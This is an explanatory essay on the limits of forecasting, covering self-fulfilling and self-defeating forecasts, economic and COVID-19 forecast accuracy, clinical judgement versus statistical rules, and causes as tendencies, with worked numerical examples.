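A system is reflexive when its members change it by reacting to forecasts and policies about it. A forecast that a bank will fail can be self-fulfilling, because depositors who hear it may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If farmers hear that potatoes will be scarce and expensive, they may plant more and bring the price down, which would make the forecast self-defeating.

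A published forecast can be correct even when publishing it changes the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*.

Suppose that potatoes sell for 400 − 2Q pounds a tonne, where Q is the harvest in thousands of tonnes, and that farmers who expect a price of F plant enough to harvest 60 + 0.3F. The price that follows a published forecast of F is then

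R(F) = 400 − 2 × (60 + 0.3F) = 280 − 0.6F.

If nobody publishes a forecast and farmers expect last year's price of £200, the price will be £160. An economist who knows this and publishes "£160" will be wrong, because farmers will plant less and the price will be £184. If she had published "£184" instead, it would have been about £170. But one forecast survives its own publication. Setting R(F) equal to F gives

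F = 280 ÷ 1.6 = £175.

Farmers who believe it harvest 112,500 tonnes, which sell for £175 a tonne.

The proofs show that such a fixed point exists under quite general conditions. Suppose the outcome must lie between 0 and 100, and that R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so the difference between outcome and forecast must be zero for some forecast in that range, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

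The forecaster still has to find that point, which requires knowing how people respond to her forecast as well as how the market works. If she thought farmers were half as responsive as they are, she would forecast a price of about £169, and the actual price would be about £178.

The outcome may also not change continuously with the forecast, and then there may be no correct forecast to announce. Suppose a recession has a 70 percent chance of happening, but the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates if a trusted forecaster puts the chance at 50 percent or more. The cut would lower the chance to 10 percent. Any forecast of 50 percent or more would then be too high, and any lower forecast would be too low because the chance would stay at 70 percent. If the Federal Reserve instead responded gradually, lowering the chance by 0.4 percentage points for each point in the forecast, a forecast of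 50 percent would be correct, because 70 − 0.4 × 50 = 50.

A system may also have several fixed points. Either "the bank is safe" or "the bank will fail" can come true if depositors believe it, so a forecast may be correct more because the forecaster influenced depositors than because she understood the bank.

Central banks deal with part of this problem by publishing projections that are conditional on an assumed path for interest rates. The Bank of England assumes that rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even if its own committee expects something else. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) treats this conditionality as one of the main themes in central-bank forecasting. Conditional projections are harder to score because actual rates may differ from the assumed path. In 2022 the Bank raised rates further than its earlier projections had assumed, which pushed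 inflation down and offset part of the forecast error from energy prices.

### When theory predicts unpredictability

Economists can reply that some of their theories imply forecasting should fail. If traders knew that a share selling for £100 would sell for £110 tomorrow, they would buy it today until the price was close to £110. The price therefore already reflects what they know and moves mainly when they learn something new. A reliable public method for forecasting share prices would be evidence against this theory.

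Charles Engel and Kenneth West applied the idea to Meese and Rogoff's result in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* (2005). In a simple version, today's exchange rate is an average of current economic conditions and the rate that traders expect next month:

rate today = (1 − b) × conditions today + b × expected rate next month

Rearranging gives

expected change = (1 − b) × (expected rate next month − conditions today).

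Traders care mostly about the future, so b is close to 1. If b is 0.98 and the expected rate is 5 percent above the level that current conditions alone would justify, the expected change is only 0.1 percent. Exchange rates often move by 2 or 3 percent in a month, so a forecaster who knew the true model would barely beat a random walk. This also helps explain why the models failed even when given the later values of money supplies and incomes, since exchange rates depend on what traders expect well beyond those dates. But failing to beat a random walk gives little support to a theory that makes one so hard to beat, so the theory needs other tests.

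The argument does not carry over directly to recessions, because nobody can make a forecast recession disappear by trading next year's output. The economist Scott Sumner gave a different defence on Econlib in 2023. He compared economists to structural engineers, whose job is to prevent bridges from collapsing rather than to predict when they will. He argued that the Federal Reserve would usually prevent a recession if it could foresee one, so most recessions that happen are ones nobody foresaw.

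This may account for some missed recessions, but it does not explain the false alarm of 2022 very well, since the Federal Reserve kept raising rates until July 2023. It also does not explain why forecasters miss recessions that have already begun. Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so a central bank can do little in April of a recession year to prevent the fall in output, yet the April forecasts that An and colleagues collected still missed 69 of 153 recessions. This is partly because economists learn the present state of the economy late, from figures that statisticians revise for years. Ahir and Loungani recall that in August 1990, a month after a recession had begun in the United States, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that anyone who thought the country was already in recession was almost certainly wrong.

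## Epidemics: mechanistic and statistical models in the COVID-19 pandemic

Forecasts can change the course of an epidemic, as they can that of an economy, because people who hear that hospitals are about to fill up may stay at home. But epidemiologists agree far more about the basic mechanism of epidemics than economists do about that of economies. A virus spreads when infected people meet people who can still catch it, and it slows down as fewer susceptible people remain. In early 2020, however, epidemiologists lacked the parameters, because nobody knew how long people with COVID-19 stayed infectious, how many infections the tests were missing or how far people would cut their contacts.

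### The SIR model and the reproduction number

The simplest mechanistic model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the removed (R), who have recovered or died. Their numbers change at these daily rates:

dS/dt = −βSI/N
dI/dt = βSI/N − γI
dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible. People stop being infectious at the rate γ, so they stay infectious for 1/γ days on average. The basic reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible:

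R₀ = β/γ

Almost everyone is susceptible at first, so the number of infected people grows exponentially from its starting value, I₀:

I(t) = I₀ × e^((R₀ − 1)γt)

The epidemic spreads if R₀ is above 1. It peaks when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R₀, because each infected person then infects only one other. Solving the equations gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

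peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

Early case counts show the growth rate, (R₀ − 1)γ. But the height of the peak depends on R₀ alone, and different values of R₀ can produce the same growth rate if γ also differs.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

Suppose a new virus reaches a country of 10 million people. Tests find 40 new cases on the first day, and cases then double every 4.6 days, a growth rate of 0.15 a day. An epidemiologist could explain these figures by assuming that people stay infectious for either ten days or four.

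| | Infectious for 10 days | Infectious for 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| γ | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| R₀ | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| New cases, first day | 40 | 40 |
| New cases, three weeks later | 932 | 932 |
| Most people infected at once | 2.3 million | 0.8 million |
| Total infected by the end | 8.9 million | 6.4 million |

After three weeks the two versions still agree to within one case a day, yet one peak is nearly three times as high as the other. Missed infections make the peak even harder to predict from early counts. If tests find only one infection in ten, the early counts in the first column would change by less than 2 percent, but the peak would come about 15 days sooner, at about 29,000 reported cases a day instead of 294,000.

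The epidemiologist could settle some of this by studying how long patients stay infectious and by testing a random sample of people for past infection. Such studies take time and may not determine every parameter. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, point out that the remaining parameters often let a model fit the data in many ways.

They showed this with Spain's first wave. They added a lockdown to the SIR model, with susceptible people entering confinement at a rate q and leaving it at a rate p. In the long run only a share p/(p + q) of them remains in circulation, so the lockdown stops the epidemic only if R₀ × p/(p + q) is below 1. Under a weaker lockdown, growth slows for a while and then settles at a new exponential rate. The curve of cases bends in both situations, so a bend does not show that the lockdown is strong enough to stop the epidemic.

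Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past data closely, but gave a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would stop the epidemic and a 74 percent chance that it would only slow it. Cases peaked around 18 April. The peak does not show that the forecast was wrong, because the model had allowed for that outcome and because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, after the data ended.

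Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated noiseless data from a version of the model in which the lockdown fails. Forecasts based on the growth phase still varied widely, and they included a 3 percent chance that the lockdown would succeed. The model could also fit the data closely with unrealistic parameters. The typical values from the Spanish fit imply that people stayed infectious for 48 days and that R₀ was about 20. Castro and colleagues warn that such values are only "effective", because they also reflect whatever the model leaves out.

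In weather forecasting, errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow, whereas in epidemic forecasting the damage comes from errors in a parameter. If an epidemiologist estimates a growth rate of 0.17 a day when it is really 0.15, her forecast will be 32 percent too high after two weeks. If growth continued for eight weeks, her forecast would be about three times the true figure.

Chance adds further uncertainty when there are few cases. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* calculates how much outbreaks would vary in size even if epidemiologists knew the parameters exactly. In the paper's simplest model, if each case infects an average of 0.5 people, outbreaks that start from a single case have an average size of two people and a standard deviation of about 2.4.

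### Imperial's projections and IHME's curve

Two models dominated public discussion in the spring of 2020. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published by Imperial College London on 16 March, simulated individuals in Great Britain and the United States who met at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. It assumed that R₀ was 2.4 and that 0.9 percent of infected people would die. It also had to assume how people would respond to each policy, for example that half of households would comply with a request to quarantine.

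The simulation projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding the elderly for a few months roughly halved these figures. With stricter measures, which governments would turn on and off as intensive-care cases rose and fell, it projected between 5,600 and 120,000 British deaths over two years, depending on the measures, the number of cases that triggered them and R₀.

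The first COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths rather than simulating infections. It used places that had already passed their peak, such as Wuhan, as a guide to the curve's shape, and assumed that social distancing would continue. In early April 2020 IHME forecast about 60,000 American deaths by August, but the country passed that number before the end of April.

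A bell curve must fall about as fast as it rises. Castro and colleagues criticise similar curves for being unable to represent an epidemic that slows without stopping, or the months-long plateaus seen in Spain and Italy. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* notes that a curve fitted during a lockdown is unlikely to work after the lockdown ends. IHME later built a model that did simulate transmission.

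IHME's figure was a forecast, so the death count could show that it was wrong. Report 9 is harder to judge. By January 2022 the United Kingdom had recorded more than 150,000 deaths from COVID-19, less than a third of the 510,000 projected if nothing was done but more than any of the figures for strict measures. Neither comparison tests the simulation, because new variants and vaccines arrived and the government did not follow any of the simulated policies for the full two years. Ferguson and colleagues called the do-nothing case unlikely in the sentence that introduced it, but they also wrote "we predict" throughout, which made it easy to mistake their projections for forecasts.

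Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran Imperial's code with the data available in March 2020. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, their results suggested that no mitigation strategy could keep British deaths below 200,000 without an effective vaccine. This supports Imperial's doubts about mitigation, but it tests what follows from the model's assumptions rather than whether they were right. If modellers could blame every mismatch on a failed assumption, no outcome would count against a model, so a fair test has to check the assumptions separately from what follows from them.

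### Whether forecasting failed

In 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues said that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes their list of causes, which includes poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates too sensitive to small changes, a lack of transparency and groupthink. Vikram Patel, a professor of public health at Harvard, blamed modellers' predictions of "mountains of dead bodies" for the panic.

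*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* responds to Patel that the largest figures were worst cases, calculated on the assumption that nobody intervened, and that a dire prediction can reduce cases by changing people's behaviour. Both replies are fair for Report 9, but they do not excuse the error in IHME's forecast, which already assumed social distancing and was too low. They also do not show that anyone could forecast the epidemic well. Showing that would require a large set of forecasts recorded in advance.

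The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting such forecasts in April 2020. Teams submitted ranges as well as single numbers, and the hub scored them with the weighted interval score, where lower is better. The score for each range is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so it penalizes both very wide ranges and false precision. For a range that should contain the outcome half the time, the penalty is four times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. A forecaster who gives such a range of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if 150 people die, and 220 if 230 die. The full score is a weighted average over several ranges and the central estimate.

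Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. Eighteen models beat a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as in the most recent week. The ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts, had 39 percent less error than the baseline, and its 95 percent ranges contained the outcome 90 percent of the time.

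The best single model had 37 percent less error than the baseline, so combining forecasts gained little over using that model alone. But nobody could have known in advance which model would be best. The combined forecast, or ensemble, was the most accurate for a given week and place less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

Forecasts of new cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers 9.7 million of them and finds that only seven of 22 sets of forecasts beat the baseline for states and territories. The ensemble did, but during the growth phases of three major waves, 95 percent ranges contained the outcome less than half the time. Forecasters predicted rising cases most often for weeks when cases were peaking. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped posting case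 forecasts in December 2021. As the Omicron variant spread, reported cases in most places fell outside the 95 percent range in the last set it posted.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people test positive before they die. A forecaster can estimate from this week's cases how many deaths will follow, but has no equally good early sign of next month's cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes most case forecasting as little more than extending the current trend. Even the death forecasts were usually too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling.

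Ioannidis and colleagues were therefore right about many early forecasts, and later forecasts of cases also failed when people needed them most. But their verdict is too broad, because forecasts of deaths a few weeks ahead had real skill.

### Projections several months ahead

A second group, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, asked teams what would happen over the next three to twelve months under four stated scenarios. A round might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* tries to separate errors caused by bad assumptions from errors caused by bad models. The evaluators first excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they scored only the scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31 percent of the original combinations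 of scenario and week.

Unanticipated variants made seven of the 14 published rounds of projections obsolete, after 22 weeks on average. In the weeks that the evaluators scored, the combined projections had 46 percent less error than a forecast of no change for cases, 39 percent less for hospital admissions and 58 percent less for deaths. They had 41 to 104 percent more error than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which could use more recent data. These figures somewhat overstate the projections' accuracy, because the evaluators chose the best scenarios after the event, which a forecaster cannot do.

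Correct assumptions about a variant did not always produce accurate projections. The scenarios for the Delta variant in 2021 covered its true transmissibility, but the models still got the timing and size of the wave wrong. Vaccine protection had waned unexpectedly fast, and people had changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer. The models did far better on the first Omicron wave, when much was already known about the variant from South African data and behaviour was fairly stable. Overall, the projections identified only 24 percent of the periods in which the epidemic was growing.

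### Mechanistic against statistical models

Epidemiologists had reason to expect mechanistic and statistical models to serve different purposes. *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* explains that modellers mostly use mechanistic models to compare policies and tune statistical ones for accurate forecasts. It treats this difference as an instance of the old dispute over explanation and prediction.

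At horizons of one to four weeks, neither mechanistic nor statistical models were consistently more accurate. Cramer and colleagues found both kinds among the best forecasters of deaths. IHME's later transmission model had 21 percent less error than the baseline, and a time-series model from Carnegie Mellon University had 22 percent less. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found no approach consistently better for cases, and about a third of the models did worse than a straight line through recent counts. It also found no advantage for ensembles, but it scored only single-number forecasts, so an ensemble could not score better by giving ranges that reflected the uncertainty more accurately. These comparisons cannot show how much knowledge of transmission contributed, because the teams also differed in their data and skill, and many models combined both approaches.

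Simulated outbreaks avoid some of these complications. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* used a detailed simulation of COVID-19 to generate outbreaks, then compared 14 models' forecasts of hospital cases one and two weeks ahead. Every model, mechanistic or statistical, was sometimes the best and sometimes the worst. Models that represented transmission had no consistent advantage over such short periods, even though transmission between simulated people produced all of the data.

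Forecasts became less accurate further ahead, but so did the baseline, which assumed that deaths would stay the same as last week. Four-week forecasts of deaths had about 76 percent more error than one-week forecasts, yet 19 models beat the baseline at four weeks and only 11 at one week. The baseline is hard to beat at one week because little has had time to change. The two teams that forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for every state had about three to four times as much error at that range as at one week, largely because they failed to allow for new waves.

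Knowledge of the mechanism is most useful when conditions change. In early 2021, two detailed simulations of Poland anticipated a fall in cases after new restrictions, while most models extended the rise. The simulations' designers knew the country well and had learned from its earlier restrictions. The evaluation of German and Polish forecasts calls this a rare exception. Most models in the Scenario Hub, which projected several months ahead, were mechanistic, because a model has to represent vaccination or a new variant to estimate its effect. The hub's results therefore show that mechanistic models can beat a "no change" forecast when their assumptions are roughly correct, but not that they beat good statistical models at that range.

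Since the pandemic, statistical forecasters have had several years of records to learn from, which nobody would have in the first weeks of a new disease. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün and colleagues at Google reported that their system had written 14 programs that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the CDC's ensemble. They tested the programs on past data, which is easier than forecasting a season in progress.

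## Clinical judgement against statistical rules

A computer model of an epidemic applies the same equations to every set of figures, but a psychiatrist judging whether a patient is likely to attempt suicide may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, however well she understands her patients. Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of fixed rules to measure how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy.

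### The comparison Meehl framed

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using the same information about a person to predict an outcome, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. An expert combines the information in her head, guided by her understanding of the case, while a statistical rule uses a formula or a table of what similar people did in the past. The information can include the expert's own interview notes, so the comparison concerns only how to combine it. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers. Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions.

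In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as whether he had ever held a job, and gave one point for each favourable fact. Two prison psychiatrists judged the same kind of cases. When they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time. When they predicted that he would violate it, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time. Burgess's rule predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. It was right 86 percent of the time when it predicted success and 51 percent when it predicted a violation, about as often as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

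### How often the rules win

Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in 1954. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 comparisons of clinical judgement with statistical rules from medicine, psychology and education. It treated small differences in accuracy as ties. In 2006 the psychologist Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, limited to mental-health practitioners and covering 56 years of research. Their strictest selection contained 48 comparisons.

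| | Grove and colleagues | Ægisdóttir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule more accurate | 46% | 52% |
| About equal | 48% | 38% |
| Expert more accurate | 6% | 10% |
| Average advantage of the rule | about 10% | 13% |

The rule's average advantage is modest, and in many of the studies neither method predicted well. But even a tie favours the rule, because it costs almost nothing to apply. The experts did better in only eight of Grove and colleagues' 136 comparisons. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl attribute these exceptions to chance and to the experts having more information than the rule used.

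The advantage of statistical rules is less clear in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that doctors and rules probably differ mainly in how much evidence they require before diagnosing a disease. A doctor who orders a scan for every doubtful patient will miss few cases but raise many false alarms. A stricter rule will miss more cases and raise fewer false alarms, even if it is no better at distinguishing the sick from the healthy. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a needless scan.

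Recht objects more generally that rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them relapse. Someone who has only the records can do no better than forecast 30 percent for every patient, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. A clinician who gives half of them 10 percent and the other half 50 percent, without being able to tell them apart, gets a worse score, 0.25.

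Recht's argument proves less than it seems to, because the 30 percent is known only afterwards. A real rule has to estimate it from earlier patients, who may have been different. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a crude formula from one hospital will beat an experienced clinician in another, so we did learn something from the studies. The argument also assumes that the clinician knows nothing beyond the records, which defenders of clinical judgement deny.

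### Inconsistent judges and equal weights

Suppose an admissions tutor compares two applicants for a doctoral programme. One has an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Among all applicants, exam scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 70, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. To add the two scores, she first has to express each as a number of standard deviations above or below its average:

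first applicant: 1.43 − 1.00 = 0.43
second applicant: 0.43 + 1.00 = 1.43

With equal weights, the second applicant is ahead by one point. Suppose the tutor believes in equal weights but judges by eye, and her total for each file varies with her mood and the files she has just read, with a standard deviation of one point. She will then put the first applicant ahead about one time in four. If exam scores and grades are uncorrelated, and totals calculated by the rule have a correlation of 0.5 with later success, her totals will have a correlation of only about 0.41, nearly a fifth lower, because she applies the same weights inconsistently.

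An analyst could recover most of that loss by fitting a formula to the tutor's past judgements and using it in her place, because her daily variations would average out. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg tried it on 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated for 26 of the 29 clinicians.

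The obvious explanation is that the formula keeps the expert's insight and removes her inconsistency. Dawes and a colleague tested this by also trying formulas with random weights, choosing only the direction of each weight by judgement. Higher grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. The figures below are correlations with the actual outcome.

| Prediction | Experts or judges | Formula imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
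|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, so the judges' opinions about how much each fact should count added nothing. Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four rows because weights estimated from few cases contain a lot of error, which was also the agronomist's problem. Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per variable before they reliably do better than equal ones.

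Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. If the tutor counted the exam twice as heavily, her two applicants would tie. But over many applicants, the totals from the two formulas would correlate at 0.95.

Some of Dawes's evidence is weak. He could compare the Oregon admissions committee's judgements with later faculty ratings for only 23 students, so the true correlation between the two could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 0.6. In two of his other comparisons, the judges were students. Goldberg's clinicians provide a stronger test, and only five of the 29 beat a formula with equal weights.

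None of these rules could have existed without people who knew what to measure. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the recorded features did. The doctors understood the disease well enough to identify the relevant signs, but they combined them poorly.

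### The broken leg

The best defence of clinical judgement comes from Meehl himself. He imagined a table showing that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays. A friend who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg should ignore the table. No rule can include every such fact in advance, but someone who understands why people go to the cinema will recognise a relevant fact when it comes up.

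Meehl accepted this, but he wanted to count how often people are right when they make exceptions. Suppose that over 200 Fridays Glotz stays at home 20 times, once because of the leg. Someone who always predicts that he will go is wrong 20 times, and a friend who overrides the table only for the leg is wrong 19 times. If she also overrides it on 20 Fridays when he seems tired, and tiredness makes no difference, he will still go on 18 of those evenings and she will be wrong 35 times in all. The broken leg is a convincing example because it is unmistakable and its effect is nearly certain, but most of the exceptions that experts make are more like the tiredness.

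Bail judges in the United States often see a defendant's risk score and may depart from what it recommends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied these departures. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have misbehaved if released, so they used differences between judges to estimate it. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant facts it lacked and to react less to dramatic ones. Some judges can therefore recognise when a case calls for an exception, but a court that lets every judge override the algorithm will lose accuracy overall.

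In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw a patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI system's reading of the X-ray. The history, which the AI system did not have, made the radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. Seeing the AI reading did not improve accuracy on average, although that reading was often better than their own. They combined the two readings badly, giving the AI's too little weight and treating it as independent of their own even though both came from the same image.

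In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the doctors without access. Written cases leave little room for "broken legs", facts a doctor notices about a patient that the model was not given, because everything relevant is on the page. The trial still shows that access to a better forecast is not enough to make people use it.

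*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help where people were more accurate than the system and to hurt where they were less accurate.

Experts are still needed to notice when a rule has gone out of date, as the lodger's rule about the bath did when the landlord fitted a new tap. Recht points out that medical risk scores lose accuracy within years but may stay in use for decades.

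### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Some experts make excellent judgements without any rule. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not say how, but interviewers identified the signs they were using, some of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why such nurses succeed where many clinical psychologists fail. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition works.

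In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuitive judgement. The environment must contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse judging whether a baby has an infection can see signs of it, and she finds out within days whether she was right. A share trader has no such signs, since the price already reflects whatever is publicly known. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor's predictions of which patients would develop typhoid often came true because he infected them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands.

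The same person can meet these conditions for one task but not for another. A psychotherapist may learn within minutes how a patient takes a remark, but hear only years later, if ever, how the patient's life turned out. Her success at judging immediate reactions can make her overconfident about predicting long-term outcomes. People cannot tell from their own confidence which of their judgements are reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

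Kahneman and Klein expect statistical rules to outperform people at both extremes of predictability. When the signs are weak, rules detect them better and apply them consistently. When the signs are almost perfect, people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. Experts may do as well as rules between these extremes, but Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition don't specify how reliable a sign must be or how quickly feedback must come. The conditions are more useful for identifying untrustworthy intuitions than for confirming good ones.

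### Specialists and world events

Political forecasters get slow feedback and unreliable signs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting their forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to give probabilities for events such as a government losing power. Many questions asked whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. He scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't.

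Specialists forecast no better in their own field than experts from other fields did, and simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than both groups. But both groups did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing. Knowledge therefore improved accuracy up to roughly the level of a well-informed outsider, and further knowledge added almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein describe the experts from other fields as "untrained readers of newspapers", which makes the specialists look worse than they were.

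The accuracy of people's forecasts depended more on how they reasoned than on what they specialised in. Experts who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field. Tetlock suggested that their knowledge helped them build a more persuasive case for the outcome they already expected.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. The example shows that nobody could have foretold the century's course, but not that every political question is impossible to forecast. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. About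 an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent, and working in teams also helped. The best 2 percent, whom the researchers called superforecasters, stayed well ahead in later years, so luck cannot explain their results. Few of them were specialists in the subjects they forecast. But most questions closed within a year, so the project provides little evidence about the longer forecasts Kahneman and Klein meant.

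In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. One plausible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and needs facilities that a specialist knows how to look for, while borders often change after a sudden collapse. Specialist knowledge therefore helps with some questions more than others, even over the same 25 years. Tetlock's earlier averages cannot show how much it helps in a field he did not test, such as AI, where researchers have since compared specialists with general forecasters directly.

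## Causes that act as tendencies in open systems

A political specialist can often name the pressures pushing a government towards collapse without being able to say whether it will fall, because other pressures hold it up. Some philosophers think most sciences are in this position. In their view, scientists discover tendencies, which are the effects that causes push towards, whether or not other causes prevent them. Most events result from many tendencies at once, so someone who knows one of them may be able to explain a good deal but forecast very little.

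### A leaf in the wind

A stone dropped from ten metres lands almost directly below, 1.4 seconds later. A leaf dropped from the same height falls at about a metre a second, so it takes about ten seconds to land. If the average wind during that time could be anything up to 4 metres a second, the leaf could land anywhere up to 40 metres away. Gravity acts on the leaf throughout its fall, and physicists understand gravity equally well in both cases.

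In an 1836 essay on the method of economics, John Stuart Mill pointed out that a balloon seems to be an exception to the law that heavy bodies fall. He thought the real law was that heavy bodies tend to fall, which has no exceptions. By "tend" he meant that gravity pulls them downward, not that they usually fall, and gravity pulls on a rising balloon as hard as on a sinking one.

A forecast can be approximately right even when some of the causes cannot be measured. Mill's example in *A System of Logic* (1843) was the study of tides, or "tidology", which he classed as an inexact science. The sun and moon produce most of the tide, and astronomers can calculate their effect anywhere on Earth. The wind and the shape of the seabed also change the height and time of high water, often in ways that people cannot measure or foresee. Predictions of the tide are therefore approximately right. Mill thought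 astronomy was also inexact until astronomers could account for the small disturbances in the planets' paths as well as their general course.

Suppose that the sun and moon make high tides at a harbour vary with a standard deviation of 80 cm, and that the weather adds independent variation of 20 cm. A forecaster who knows only the astronomy has an average squared error of 20², or 400, while one who always predicts the average tide has 80² + 20², or 6,800. The first forecaster's skill is 1 − 400/6,800, or 0.94. The same calculation gives a skill of zero for the leaf, because gravity is the same for every leaf on the tree and so explains none of the differences in where they land. Even a strong cause helps a forecaster only to the extent that it varies and she can measure it.

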